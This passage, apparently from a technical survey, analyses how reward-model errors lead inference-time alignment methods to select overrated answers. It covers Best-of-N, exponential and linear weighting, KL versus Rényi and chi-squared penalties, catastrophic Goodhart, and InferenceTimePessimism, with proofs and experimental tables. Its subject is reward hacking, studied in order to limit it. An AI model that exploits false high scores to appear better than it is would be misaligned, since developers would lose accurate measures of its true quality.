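Best-of-N returns an overrated answer whenever at least one is among the N candidates, provided that its score is higher than all the honest ones. By the formula for rare errors given earlier, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which at a contamination rate of 1% is 15% for 16 candidates and 63% for 100. If V_N is the average quality that Best-of-N achieves without contamination, the new average is

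$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\, V_N + \left[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N\right] u$$

The derivative at ε = 0 is N(u − V_N). An answer whose false score beats all the others therefore has an influence of N times the quality gap u − V_N, whether that score is 10 or a million. Best-of-N thus has bounded influence over the distribution of answers, in the sense used in robust statistics, but a single false score can still make it choose the wrong answer in a given sample.

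These results only seem to contradict each other, because they assume different kinds of contamination. The first assumes that every set of candidates contains a false score. The second averages over all the sets that the reference model might produce, many of which contain no false score. One false score among 16 candidates is a share of 6.25%, and Best-of-N always chooses it. If 6.25% of all possible candidates had false scores, Best-of-N would return one 64% of the time, because the other 36% of sets would contain none.

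Overrated answers are chosen half the time when the contamination rate is 1 − 2^(−1/N), or roughly 0.69/N, where N is the number of candidates. That rate is 4.2% for 16 candidates, 0.69% for 100 and 0.07% for 1,000. The influence of false scores is therefore capped, but the cap rises with each additional candidate.

Its source is that Best-of-N uses only ranks. Gui and colleagues express this through the position u of an answer in the score range, measured from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. (This u is a rank and not the true quality in the earlier formulas.) Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by

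$$N u^{N-1}$$

This factor is at most N, so even an extreme false score can't make an answer more than N times as likely as it is in the reference model. With 16 candidates, Best-of-N makes an answer at the very top of the score distribution 16 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely. Answers below the 83rd percentile become less likely, and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

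*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which a model can write only five different answers. The best has a true quality of 0.9 and makes up 16% of the drafts. The rarest makes up 0.5% and has a true quality of 0.1, but it receives the highest score, 1. Another rare answer, with a true quality of 0.4, has the second-highest score, 0.92. If F_i is the combined probability of answer i and all lower-scoring answers, Best-of-N returns answer i with probability F_i^N − F_{i−1}^N.

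A single draft has an average quality of 0.31. Wahi's formula gives a peak average of 0.68 with eight candidates. The average then falls to 0.63 with 16 candidates and 0.29 with 100. With 1,000 candidates it is 0.10, because Best-of-N returns the rarest answer 99% of the time.

Raising the rarest answer's false score from 1 to 1.5 would change none of these numbers. With exponential weights, a temperature of 0.05 and unlimited candidates, the same increase would raise the chance of choosing that answer from 33% to 99.99% and lower the average quality from 0.40 to 0.10.

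Wahi also considers a version in which a scoring error gives the highest score to the worst answer, which makes up half of all drafts. Best-of-N with only two candidates chooses this answer 75% of the time, which lowers the average quality from 0.31 to 0.18. Even a rule that always chose it would only double its probability, so a density-ratio cap of 2 or more would not prevent that.

### A finite number of candidates limits every rule

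Any rule that returns one of N drafts, including Best-of-N, can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the reference model, whatever its score. The rule can only return an answer that is among the drafts, and an answer that makes up a share p of the reference model's output has a chance of at most Np of appearing there. The limit of N holds even if the rule uses the scores themselves and not just their ranks.

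This includes exponential weighting when a program applies it to N drafts. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives the exact probability that this procedure returns an answer y:

$$\pi_N(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{r_j/\lambda}}\;\mathbf{1}\{y_i = y\}\right]$$

For each possible set of drafts, the formula computes the share of the total weight that belongs to copies of y, then averages that share over all sets. The share is zero if y is absent and at most one if it is present, so the average cannot exceed the chance that y is present. An infinitely high score makes the share equal to one whenever y is present, so the rule then selects y as often as Best-of-N would.

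The table shows how the number of drafts affects each rule when 1% of drafts have a false score of 10 and the rest score 0. The rule that picks from the top four here picks from the top quarter instead, so that it applies to any number of drafts.

| Chance of returning an overrated answer | 16 drafts | 100 drafts | Unlimited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 15% | 63% | 100% |
| Exponential weights | 15% | 63% | 99.6% |
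| Linear weights (1 + r) | 6.5% | 9.2% | 10% |
| Exponential weights clipped at 4 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Random pick from the top quarter | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Uniform pick | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With 16 drafts, most of the exponential rule's protection comes from the small sample, because 85% of the sets contain no overrated answer. This protection disappears as the number of drafts grows. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), exponential weighting of a finite set of drafts converges to the ideal exponential rule as N increases. A developer who tests the rule with 16 drafts and then deploys it with 1,000 would therefore lose most of the protection, even at the same temperature.

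More drafts had the opposite effect in the first example, where they diluted a single false score because every added draft was guaranteed to be accurately scored. When the reference model itself produces the overrated drafts, each new draft is another chance to get one. With linear or clipped weights, dilution nearly cancels this effect, so the figures in the table soon level off. With exponential weights and a false score of 10, dilution would become noticeable only with thousands of accurately scored drafts for every overrated one.

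Gui and colleagues prove a related limit that holds whatever form the scoring errors take. Suppose a developer runs Best-of-N twice on the same candidates, once with the original scores and once after replacing each score, with probability π, by an arbitrary value. The two runs can differ only if at least one of the N scores was replaced. The average quality therefore changes by at most 1 − (1 − π)^N times the full range of possible quality, which is never more than Nπ times that range. Halving the error rate lets a developer use about twice as many candidates with the same guarantee. The same argument applies to any rule that chooses among N candidates by their scores.

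### When Best-of-N and exponential weights agree

Best-of-N needs only samples from the reference model, which makes it a convenient substitute for the ideal exponential rule. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when the two produce exactly the same distribution of answers. For outputs of a single step whose scores never tie, this happens only if the scores have a ceiling b and the share of scores at or below any value l is

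$$\exp\left(\frac{l-b}{\lambda(N-1)}\right) \quad \text{for } l \le b$$

With such scores, both rules make an answer at the ceiling exactly N times as likely as before. The rules would differ if a rare false score exceeded the ceiling. For N = 16 and a temperature of 1, an answer that scores 5 points above the ceiling has an influence of 16 times the quality gap under Best-of-N, and 16e⁵ (about 2,400) times the gap under the ideal exponential rule. Similar performance on ordinary scores in experiments is therefore weak evidence that the two rules will respond alike to an outlier.

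Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that the two rules become close for very long texts, even when each token depends on earlier ones. Their proof assumes that N grows exponentially with the length of the text and that the score is a sum of contributions from neighboring tokens. Neither assumption fits a reward model that gives one false high score to a whole answer. They also measure the difference between the rules as an average per token, which can be small even when the rules treat a few rare answers very differently.

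The measure they use is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the chosen answers have become. Since Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, its divergence from the reference model is at most log N. A widely used formula gives a lower value:

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 3.6 for 100, using natural logarithms. The formula is exact when scores never tie and no single answer has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence for models with a limited number of possible answers, where the exact divergence eventually stops growing as the number of candidates increases. In Wahi's example, the exact divergence cannot exceed log 200, or 5.3, because the rarest answer makes up 1 in 200 drafts and cannot become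 more than 200 times as likely.

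## Does a penalty for straying from the original model contain a false score?

Training on a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This discourages the model from exploiting false scores, because doing so requires changing its behavior. The penalty works well when false scores are modest or the answers that receive them are extremely rare. When errors have a heavy tail, it can fail completely, because a model can reach any average score with almost no penalty and without becoming more useful. Best-of-N avoids this form of the failure but can still lose all its gains in quality.

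### Why the penalty leads to exponential weights

The usual penalty is the KL divergence from the reference model, which for a model π is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is zero if π gives every answer the same probability as the reference model does, and positive otherwise. Training then aims to maximize the average score minus λ times the divergence:

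$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the best π, start from the exponential weighting rule and call it π*:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z. When this replaces r(y) in J, the reference model cancels out:

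$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and is zero only if π equals π*, so exponential weighting is the unique optimum as long as Z is finite.

If the reference model gives an answer with probability p, a model that always gives that answer has a divergence of log(1/p) from it. That is 4.6 for an answer that makes up 1 in 100 drafts and 13.8 for 1 in a million. The divergence rises by only 2.3 each time the answer becomes ten times rarer, while a false score may have no limit. The optimum gives the answer more than half the time once its score exceeds the others by about λ log(1/p). When λ is 1, a lead of 10 is enough for any answer more common than about 1 in 22,000. A higher λ raises the lead that a false score needs, but it also weakens selection among honest scores.

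### Soft Best-of-N

No program can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Soft Best-of-N, the finite-sample version described earlier, applies exponential weights to N drafts. It behaves like Best-of-N at a temperature near zero, while at a very high temperature it picks a draft at random, which is the same as generating a single draft.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues point out in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (2026) that an equivalent procedure is to add random noise to every score and return the response with the highest total. The noise is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and multiplied by λ. It can overturn a small lead but rarely one many times larger than λ.

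For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence between the ideal rule and soft Best-of-N is at most

$$\frac{1}{N} \sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

At a temperature of 1, 28 candidates guarantee a divergence below 0.01. At 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 550,000.

The paper also gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model produces them 75%, 20% and 5% of the time, and they score 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820 respectively. At a divergence of 0.60, Best-of-N with five candidates reaches an average score of 0.28, while the ideal exponential rule reaches 0.37. Best-of-N returns the middle answer 54% of the time because that answer outranks the most common one, even though its score is barely higher. The exponential rule takes the size of the scores into account and returns the top answer 41% of the time, compared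 with 23% for Best-of-N. If the 0.820 were a false score, returning that answer more often would be a disadvantage.

### Any score at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail for any reference model whose scores have a heavy tail and a finite average. For any target score and any positive limit on divergence from the reference model, some model reaches the target while staying within the limit. They call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

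The proof moves a little probability very far into the tail. Choose a threshold t, raise the combined probability of all answers that score above t to c/t, and scale down the rest evenly. The favored answers each score more than t, so they add at least c to the average. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c}{t\, \Pr(r > t)}$$

In a heavy tail, Pr(r > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so the magnitude of its logarithm grows more slowly than t. The penalty therefore approaches zero as t rises, while the gain stays at or above c.

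The table shows this construction for scores that average 0 and follow the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution used earlier (three degrees of freedom, standard deviation 1). Each row describes a model with an average score of 10.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t in the reference model | Share in the new model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 4.7 million | 1 in 15 | 0.78 |
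| 1,000 | 1 in 4.7 billion | 1 in 150 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 4.7 trillion | 1 in 1,500 | 0.014 |

If the scores followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, an average of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

The model in the last row behaves almost exactly like the reference model. It gives an answer from the far tail once in 1,500 times, so if true quality lies between 0 and 1, its average quality can differ from the reference model's by at most about 1/1,500. Kwa and colleagues show that a tiny divergence also keeps average quality close to the reference model's when quality has no upper limit, provided that its tail is light. This part of the argument doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality. It also applies to models that write one token at a time, since suitable token probabilities can produce any distribution of finished texts.

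The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed λ, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which may still improve quality. They think the failure is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. They argue that once the average score is large, a model can gain more by making its rare overrated answers more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. This argument is informal and concerns a toy model.

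The penalty contained the false score in the one case that could be measured. An automated search found a text that the Starling reward model overrated, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing that text 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.4 from Llama.

### When a looser penalty brings real gains

If the errors have a light tail and are independent of true quality, loosening the penalty does improve the answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality then grows without limit as λ approaches zero, assuming that quality itself has a light tail and no ceiling. The reason is visible in the exponential weights. If a score is the sum of the quality V and an error X, its weight splits into two factors:

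$$e^{(V+X)/\lambda} = e^{V/\lambda}\, e^{X/\lambda}$$

When the error X is independent of the quality V, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels out and the rule selects for quality as if there were no errors.

Suppose that quality and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. At a temperature of 1, average quality rises by 1 and the divergence is 1. At 0.5, quality rises by 2 and the divergence is 4. At 0.25, quality rises by 4 and the divergence is 16. In each case the score rises twice as much as quality, so half of the apparent improvement is real and half is error. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, the average of exp(X/λ) is infinite, so Z is infinite too and the training objective has no optimum.

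Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect it to fail in practice. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a case in which it does. The scores of correct and wrong answers both follow bell curves, and correct answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w), but the scores of wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c). The higher average helps Best-of-N while N is small, but the more variable scores win in the end, as in the similar case that Gui and colleagues studied, and accuracy falls to zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly N* candidates, where

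$$\log N^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

With averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, N* is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, N* is about 3,000.

The ideal exponential rule has the same weakness. With the first set of numbers, if half of the drafts are correct, the rule returns a correct answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.25. That rate falls back to 50% at 0.625 and to 0.2% at 0.25. A developer who loosens the penalty by lowering the temperature would see accuracy improve and then collapse, although none of these scores has a heavy tail.

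### Why Best-of-N avoids the cheap failure

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, conclude that Best-of-N does not suffer the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. They assume that the scores are sub-Weibull, which means that

$$\Pr(|r| \ge t) \le 2 \exp\!\left(-(t/K)^{\theta}\right)$$

K sets the scale and θ sets how heavy the tail can be. A bell curve has θ = 2, an exponential tail has θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. Under this assumption, the increase in average score from Best-of-N grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). The divergence of Best-of-N from the original model grows like log N, so a very high average score cannot come with a divergence near zero.

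The penalized objective rises with the size of a score, but the penalty for favoring an answer depends only on how rare the answer is. A more extreme false score therefore brings a larger gain for the same penalty. Best-of-N, by contrast, uses only the ranks of the scores, so making a top score more extreme changes neither its choices nor its divergence from the original model.

The theorem doesn't cover the Student's t distribution, because its power-law tail is heavier than any sub-Weibull tail. Best-of-N still has some protection, since it makes no answer more than N times as likely as under the original model. To reach an average score of 10 in the earlier example, it would need roughly 1,900 candidates and a divergence of about 6.6, while the models in the table reach that score with a divergence of 0.78 or less.

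Using ranks is not enough, as another example by Zhang and colleagues shows. Their rule runs Best-of-N with probability c/log N and otherwise picks a candidate at random. Like plain Best-of-N, it ignores the size of the scores, and its divergence from the reference model never exceeds c. Yet with θ = ½ its average score grows in proportion to log N. Plain Best-of-N is safer because searching further into the tail also moves it further from the reference model.

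More importantly, the theorem limits the score but not the loss of quality. Gui and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed and independent, Best-of-N ends up no better than a single draft as N grows. In their simulations with Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality had peaked and begun to fall by 512 candidates at every correlation between score and quality they tried. Best-of-N and the penalized objective can therefore both end with no improvement over the reference model. But Best-of-N gets there gradually, so a developer who checks true quality as N rises has a chance to stop before the improvement is lost.

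### A penalty that counts rare, extreme changes

Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_y \pi(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders average a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so a very large ratio counts heavily even if it affects few answers. From the first to the last row of the table, the KL divergence falls from 0.78 to 0.014, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.9 to 14.6. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for sub-Weibull scores, a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average score. Penalizing the divergence of order 2 leads to weights that rise linearly above a threshold, which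 connects this penalty to the linear rule.

They tested the proposal by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so Best-of-N would have made the same choices at every power. At the higher powers, however, a stronger reward model's ratings of the answers first rose and then collapsed during training with the KL penalty. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the ratings typically rose and leveled off.

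A second experiment trained a model to find sequences of tokens that a reward model overrates. An outside reward model's ratings again rose and then fell with the KL penalty, but approached a plateau with orders 2 and 4.

Both experiments measured true quality with other reward models, so they don't show how people would have judged the answers. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence when α is above 1, so part of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty rather than from the different shape of the Rényi penalty.

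### When smoothing helps

Soft Best-of-N uses the size of the scores, so its protection depends on their scale. On raw scores, it offers little protection against extreme outliers, as in the earlier example with 16 candidates.

Aminian and colleagues analyze a safer version of soft Best-of-N that first replaces each score with its percentile among the reference model's answers. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and an outlier cannot be far ahead of the next candidate. If 16 candidates have evenly spaced percentiles and the temperature is 0.1, this version picks the top one 46% of the time, whether its raw score was 10 or a million. At that temperature, even with unlimited candidates, it makes no answer more than about 10 times as likely as under the reference model, while Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely.

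For scores on this scale, they prove that the divergence from the reference model is at most

$$\log \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\, e^{-1/\lambda}}$$

With 16 candidates and a temperature of 1, this is 0.90. However many candidates the rule draws, the bound never exceeds 1/λ.

They also bound the regret, which is how far the average true quality of the chosen answers falls short of the best possible. For soft Best-of-N it is at most

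$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{score}}} + \sqrt{C_{\text{true}}}\right) + \sqrt{2 \log\left(1 + \frac{C_{\text{score}} - 1}{N}\right)} + \lambda \log C_{\text{true}}$$

C_true is one divided by the chance that a single draft is among the truly best answers, and C_score is one divided by the chance that it is among the highest-scoring answers. The quantity ε_λ (an error measure here, not a share of contamination) is close to the average squared error of the scores when λ is large. As λ approaches zero, it approaches the largest squared error on any answer.

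The three terms account for wrong scores, the limited number of drafts, and the loss from smoothing. Best-of-N has no smoothing loss, but its first term depends on the single worst error. Smoothing therefore lowers the bound if a few scores are badly wrong, most are nearly right, and good answers are not too rare. If the scores rank every answer correctly, the first term is zero and smoothing only adds loss.

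This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a lower upper bound does not prove that the regret is lower. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the reference model gives the best answer 5% of the time, 5% of the scores are wrong, and N is 256. The formulas give a bound of about 9.3 for Best-of-N and 5.2 for soft Best-of-N at its best temperature. True quality lies between 0 and 1, so the regret cannot exceed 1 under either rule.

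Aminian and colleagues had a small language model generate up to 256 answers to each of a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Reward models chose among the answers, and GPT-4o rated how harmless the chosen ones were. With a weak reward model, Best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft Best-of-N reduced the decline at some temperatures. A third reward model, also weaker than the strongest one they tested, gave a similar result. They found the useful temperatures by trying a range of values, so a developer doing the same would need some trusted ratings to compare them.

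The gain was also small: on a scale from 0 to 1, all results with the weakest reward model were between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 at every temperature tested. With ArmoRM, the strongest of the three, harmlessness rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8, so using a better reward model helped far more than smoothing choices made with a poor one.

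## Does weighting candidates linearly limit the influence of high scores?

Linear weights limit the influence of a false high score if the scores have a known ceiling. The rule can then raise an answer's probability by at most a fixed factor, however many candidates the developer draws. Without a ceiling, the influence grows in proportion to the false score. In experiments, a linear rule avoided large losses with a weak reward model but missed some of the gains with a strong one.

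### From a stricter penalty to linear weights

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argued that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent reward hacking. They proposed the chi-squared divergence instead, for training on human comparisons:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left( \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1 \right)^2$$

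The chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. If a model always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in 100 drafts, its chi-squared divergence is 49.5, and this rises to about 500,000 if the reference model gives that answer once in a million drafts. The KL divergences given earlier for these cases are only 4.6 and 13.8.

To find the best model under this penalty, write t for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The objective becomes

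$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left[ t(y)\, r(y) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(t(y) - 1\big)^2 \right]$$

The ratios cannot be negative, and their average under the reference model must be 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The marginal value r − λ(t − 1) must therefore be the same for every answer that keeps some probability. Solving for t gives a straight line, cut off at zero:

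$$t(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(y) - \tau}{\lambda}\right)$$

The threshold τ is the value that makes the ratios average to 1. With the KL penalty, log t replaces t − 1, which gives the exponential weights derived earlier.

If every answer scores above the threshold τ, then τ equals the average score minus λ, and each answer's weight is 1 + (score − average)/λ. Adding a constant to all scores then leaves the weights unchanged, so they don't depend on an arbitrary zero point as plain linear weights do. As λ shrinks, the threshold rises and the rule excludes more answers.

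Linear weighting does not necessarily limit the influence of high scores. With three candidates scoring 1, 2 and 3, the rule picks the top one two thirds of the time at λ = 1, about as often as exponential weighting does. At λ = 0.25, only the top candidate scores above the threshold of 2.25, so the rule always picks it, while exponential weighting picks it 98% of the time.

### How large a weight can become

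When scores have a fixed range, linear weights have a much lower limit than exponential ones. The table shows how this gap depends on λ by comparing the weight of a score of 1 with that of a score of 0, using the simple form 1 + r/λ for the linear rule.

| λ | Exponential weights | Linear weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
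| 0.05 | 485 million to 1 | 21 to 1 |

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 wrongly scores 1 and the rest score 0. At λ = 0.1 and with unlimited candidates, exponential weighting selects an overrated candidate 96% of the time, while linear weighting does so 1.1% of the time.

The rule with the adjustable threshold has the same limit. Its threshold is never lower than the average score minus λ, so if scores lie between 0 and R_max, no answer becomes more than 1 + R_max/λ times as likely as under the reference model. This density-ratio cap is 11 when λ = 0.1 and R_max = 1.

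### InferenceTimePessimism

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues turned this rule into a procedure for choosing among drafts, called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N candidates, scores them, and sorts the scores to find the threshold τ at which the weights average 1. It then calculates the largest weight any permitted score could have, M = (R_max − τ)/λ.

Next, the program draws up to N more candidates, one at a time. It accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by M and returns the first one it accepts, a technique called rejection sampling. If it accepts none of the N, it draws one more candidate and returns it without any selection.

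For example, suppose a model's drafts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, the ceiling is 1 and λ is 0.1. The threshold is 0.5, the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and M is 5. The program never accepts a draft with either of the two lower scores. It accepts 20% of drafts that score 0.6 and 60% of drafts that score 0.8, so the returned answer scores 0.8 three times out of four. The program accepts one draft in five on average, so 16 drafts are enough to get an accepted answer 97% of the time.

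Adding candidates makes the threshold estimate more accurate and reduces the chance that the program accepts none of them. It does not increase the selection pressure, which depends only on λ. If one draft in 1,000 had a false score of 1, this rule would return such a draft about 0.5% of the time with any large N. Best-of-N would do so 1.6% of the time with 16 candidates and 63% with 1,000.

Huang and colleagues call the procedure "scaling-monotonic", but their theorem guarantees only that quality will not fall below a certain level once N is large enough. Quality can still fall as N grows if it started above that level.

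### The guarantee and its limits

The guarantee compares the procedure with some better model π*, for instance one that gives only correct answers. It depends on the coverage coefficient, which measures how well the reference model's drafts cover the answers of π*:

$$C = \sum_y \pi^*(y)\, \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

C is how many times more likely an answer is under π* than among the drafts, averaged over the answers π* gives. If one draft in five is correct, and π* gives only correct answers in the same proportions as they appear among the drafts, C is 5. If π* always gives one particular answer that makes up 1% of the drafts, C is 100.

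The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the reward model. Let δ² be the average squared difference between score and true quality over the reference model's drafts. Huang and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a regret below

$$\frac{1}{4}\, \delta \sqrt{C}$$

for any C from 16 up to the largest value possible for the reference model. More candidates do not help, because the missing information is not in the scores. With δ = 0.01, a reward model can underrate an answer that makes up 1% of the drafts by 0.1, and a procedure that sees only the scores cannot correct this.

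The regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant times

$$\delta\sqrt{C} + \lambda C + \frac{\delta^2}{\lambda}$$

The second term is the loss from selecting too cautiously, and the third is the loss from reward hacking. Setting λ to δ/√C makes all three terms equal, so the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. With δ = 0.01 and C = 100, λ is 0.001 and each term is 0.1. The theorem then requires on the order of 10,000 candidates. Developers rarely know δ or C, so they have to find λ by trial and error.

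Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, but with a term δ√N that grows with the number of candidates. Huang and colleagues also prove that for every large enough N, there is a case in which the regret of Best-of-N is at least proportional to δ√N, apart from logarithmic factors and until it reaches the full range of quality. Even with the best choice of N, its regret can shrink no faster than δ^(2/3), which is much slower than δ when errors are small.

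A simplified version of their proof uses three kinds of answer. Suppose that 1% of answers have a quality of 1 and a score of 0.93. One answer in 20,000 is worthless but scores 1, and the rest have a quality and a score of 0. The average squared error is 0.0001, so δ is 0.01. Best-of-N with 10,000 candidates still returns the worthless answer 39% of the time. With unlimited candidates, the linear rule returns it 0.8% of the time at λ = 0.001.

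Exponential weights can also handle this case, returning the worthless answer 1% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. But they are much more sensitive to the temperature than the linear rule is to λ. Dividing the temperature by ten raises their failure rate to 85%, while dividing λ by ten raises the linear rule's failure rate to 4%.

### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested the procedure on GSM8K, on the harder MATH benchmark, and on the college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with a single draft when Mistral-7B wrote the answers. Each column is a reward model, labeled with its size in billions of parameters.

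| | OpenAssistant (1.4) | Gemma (2) | Llama (3) | ArmoRM (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, linear rule | +4% | +25% | +57% | +53% |
| GSM8K, Best-of-N | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| MMLU, linear rule | +1% | +15% | +35% | +25% |
| MMLU, Best-of-N | −2% | +13% | +37% | +22% |
| MATH, linear rule | +10% | +46% | +130% | +91% |
| MATH, Best-of-N | −20% | +47% | +133% | +102% |

The linear rule turned the losses with the OpenAssistant model into small gains. With ArmoRM, it reduced the improvement on GSM8K by about ten percentage points, well beyond the standard errors of about two points. The differences on MMLU are all within the noise. A strong reward model already ranks correct answers at the top, so weighting candidates linearly mostly discards useful information.

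The other reference models showed the same pattern. With Phi-3-Mini, Phi-3-Small and Llama-3-3B included, the published results cover 44 combinations of reference model, task and reward model. The linear rule had higher average accuracy than Best-of-N in 20 of the 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of the 22 with the two larger ones. With Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, for example, the linear rule gained 0.9% with the OpenAssistant model, while Best-of-N lost 5.6%. With ArmoRM, the linear rule gained 12.4%, compared with 13.1% for Best-of-N. Many of the differences across the 44 combinations were too small to be statistically significant.

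The comparison also favored the linear rule, because the researchers chose its best λ in each case but ran Best-of-N with 8,192 candidates throughout. They acknowledge that Best-of-N performs about as well when N is tuned. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reports that tuned Best-of-N mostly did better, either in accuracy or in the number of candidates it needed. Block also co-wrote the original study.

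Huang and colleagues suspect that the gains were small because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong. A model that gives all correct answers in their usual proportions makes each of them more likely by the same factor. The average factor, C, then equals the largest factor, and their theory predicts that tuned Best-of-N is nearly optimal. When quality has many levels, the two factors can be far apart. In a construction from their proofs, the average can be below 8 while the largest is about a million. Huang and colleagues also tried open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the answers, but 128 questions with five repetitions each were too few to tell the methods apart.

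The linear rule reduced reward hacking over a range of values of λ, but λ usually had to be tuned to avoid it entirely. Accuracy also dipped at small values of λ, because the program in the experiments returned the Best-of-N choice whenever it accepted no candidate.

Later studies agree on the main result. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) used the same setup and again found less reward hacking with InferenceTimePessimism than with Best-of-N. Hsu and colleagues compared the rules with up to 1,024 candidates on the same three tasks and on general instructions where another reward model stood in for true quality. Best-of-N and exponential weights eventually got worse in many of these tests. The linear rule did not, but it stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable.

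Part of this early leveling off may come from the weights 1 + r/λ that Hsu and colleagues use, which have no adjustable threshold. With these weights, a candidate that scores 1 has less than twice the weight of one that scores 0.5, however small λ is, whereas the exact solution can give the lower-scoring candidate zero weight. The two forms agree only when the threshold is zero or negative, which means selection is fairly soft.

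### Is the influence really bounded?

The limit of 1 + R_max/λ exists because the scores are bounded, not because the weighting is linear. The mean would likewise have bounded influence if all readings had to lie between 0 and 1. Many reward models have unbounded scores, since training on comparisons fixes only the differences between them.

The influence function shows what happens without a ceiling. Let w(r) be the weight of an overrated answer and u its true quality. V is the average quality of the answers that the rule normally returns, and Q is the average quality of all drafts that score above the threshold. For the exact rule, the influence is

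$$IF(r, u) = w(r)\,(u - Q) + (Q - V)$$

This differs from the earlier formula for weighting rules because the threshold moves when a false score enters the data. For a bad answer, u is below Q, and the harm grows linearly with the score, without limit, though much more slowly than under exponential weights.

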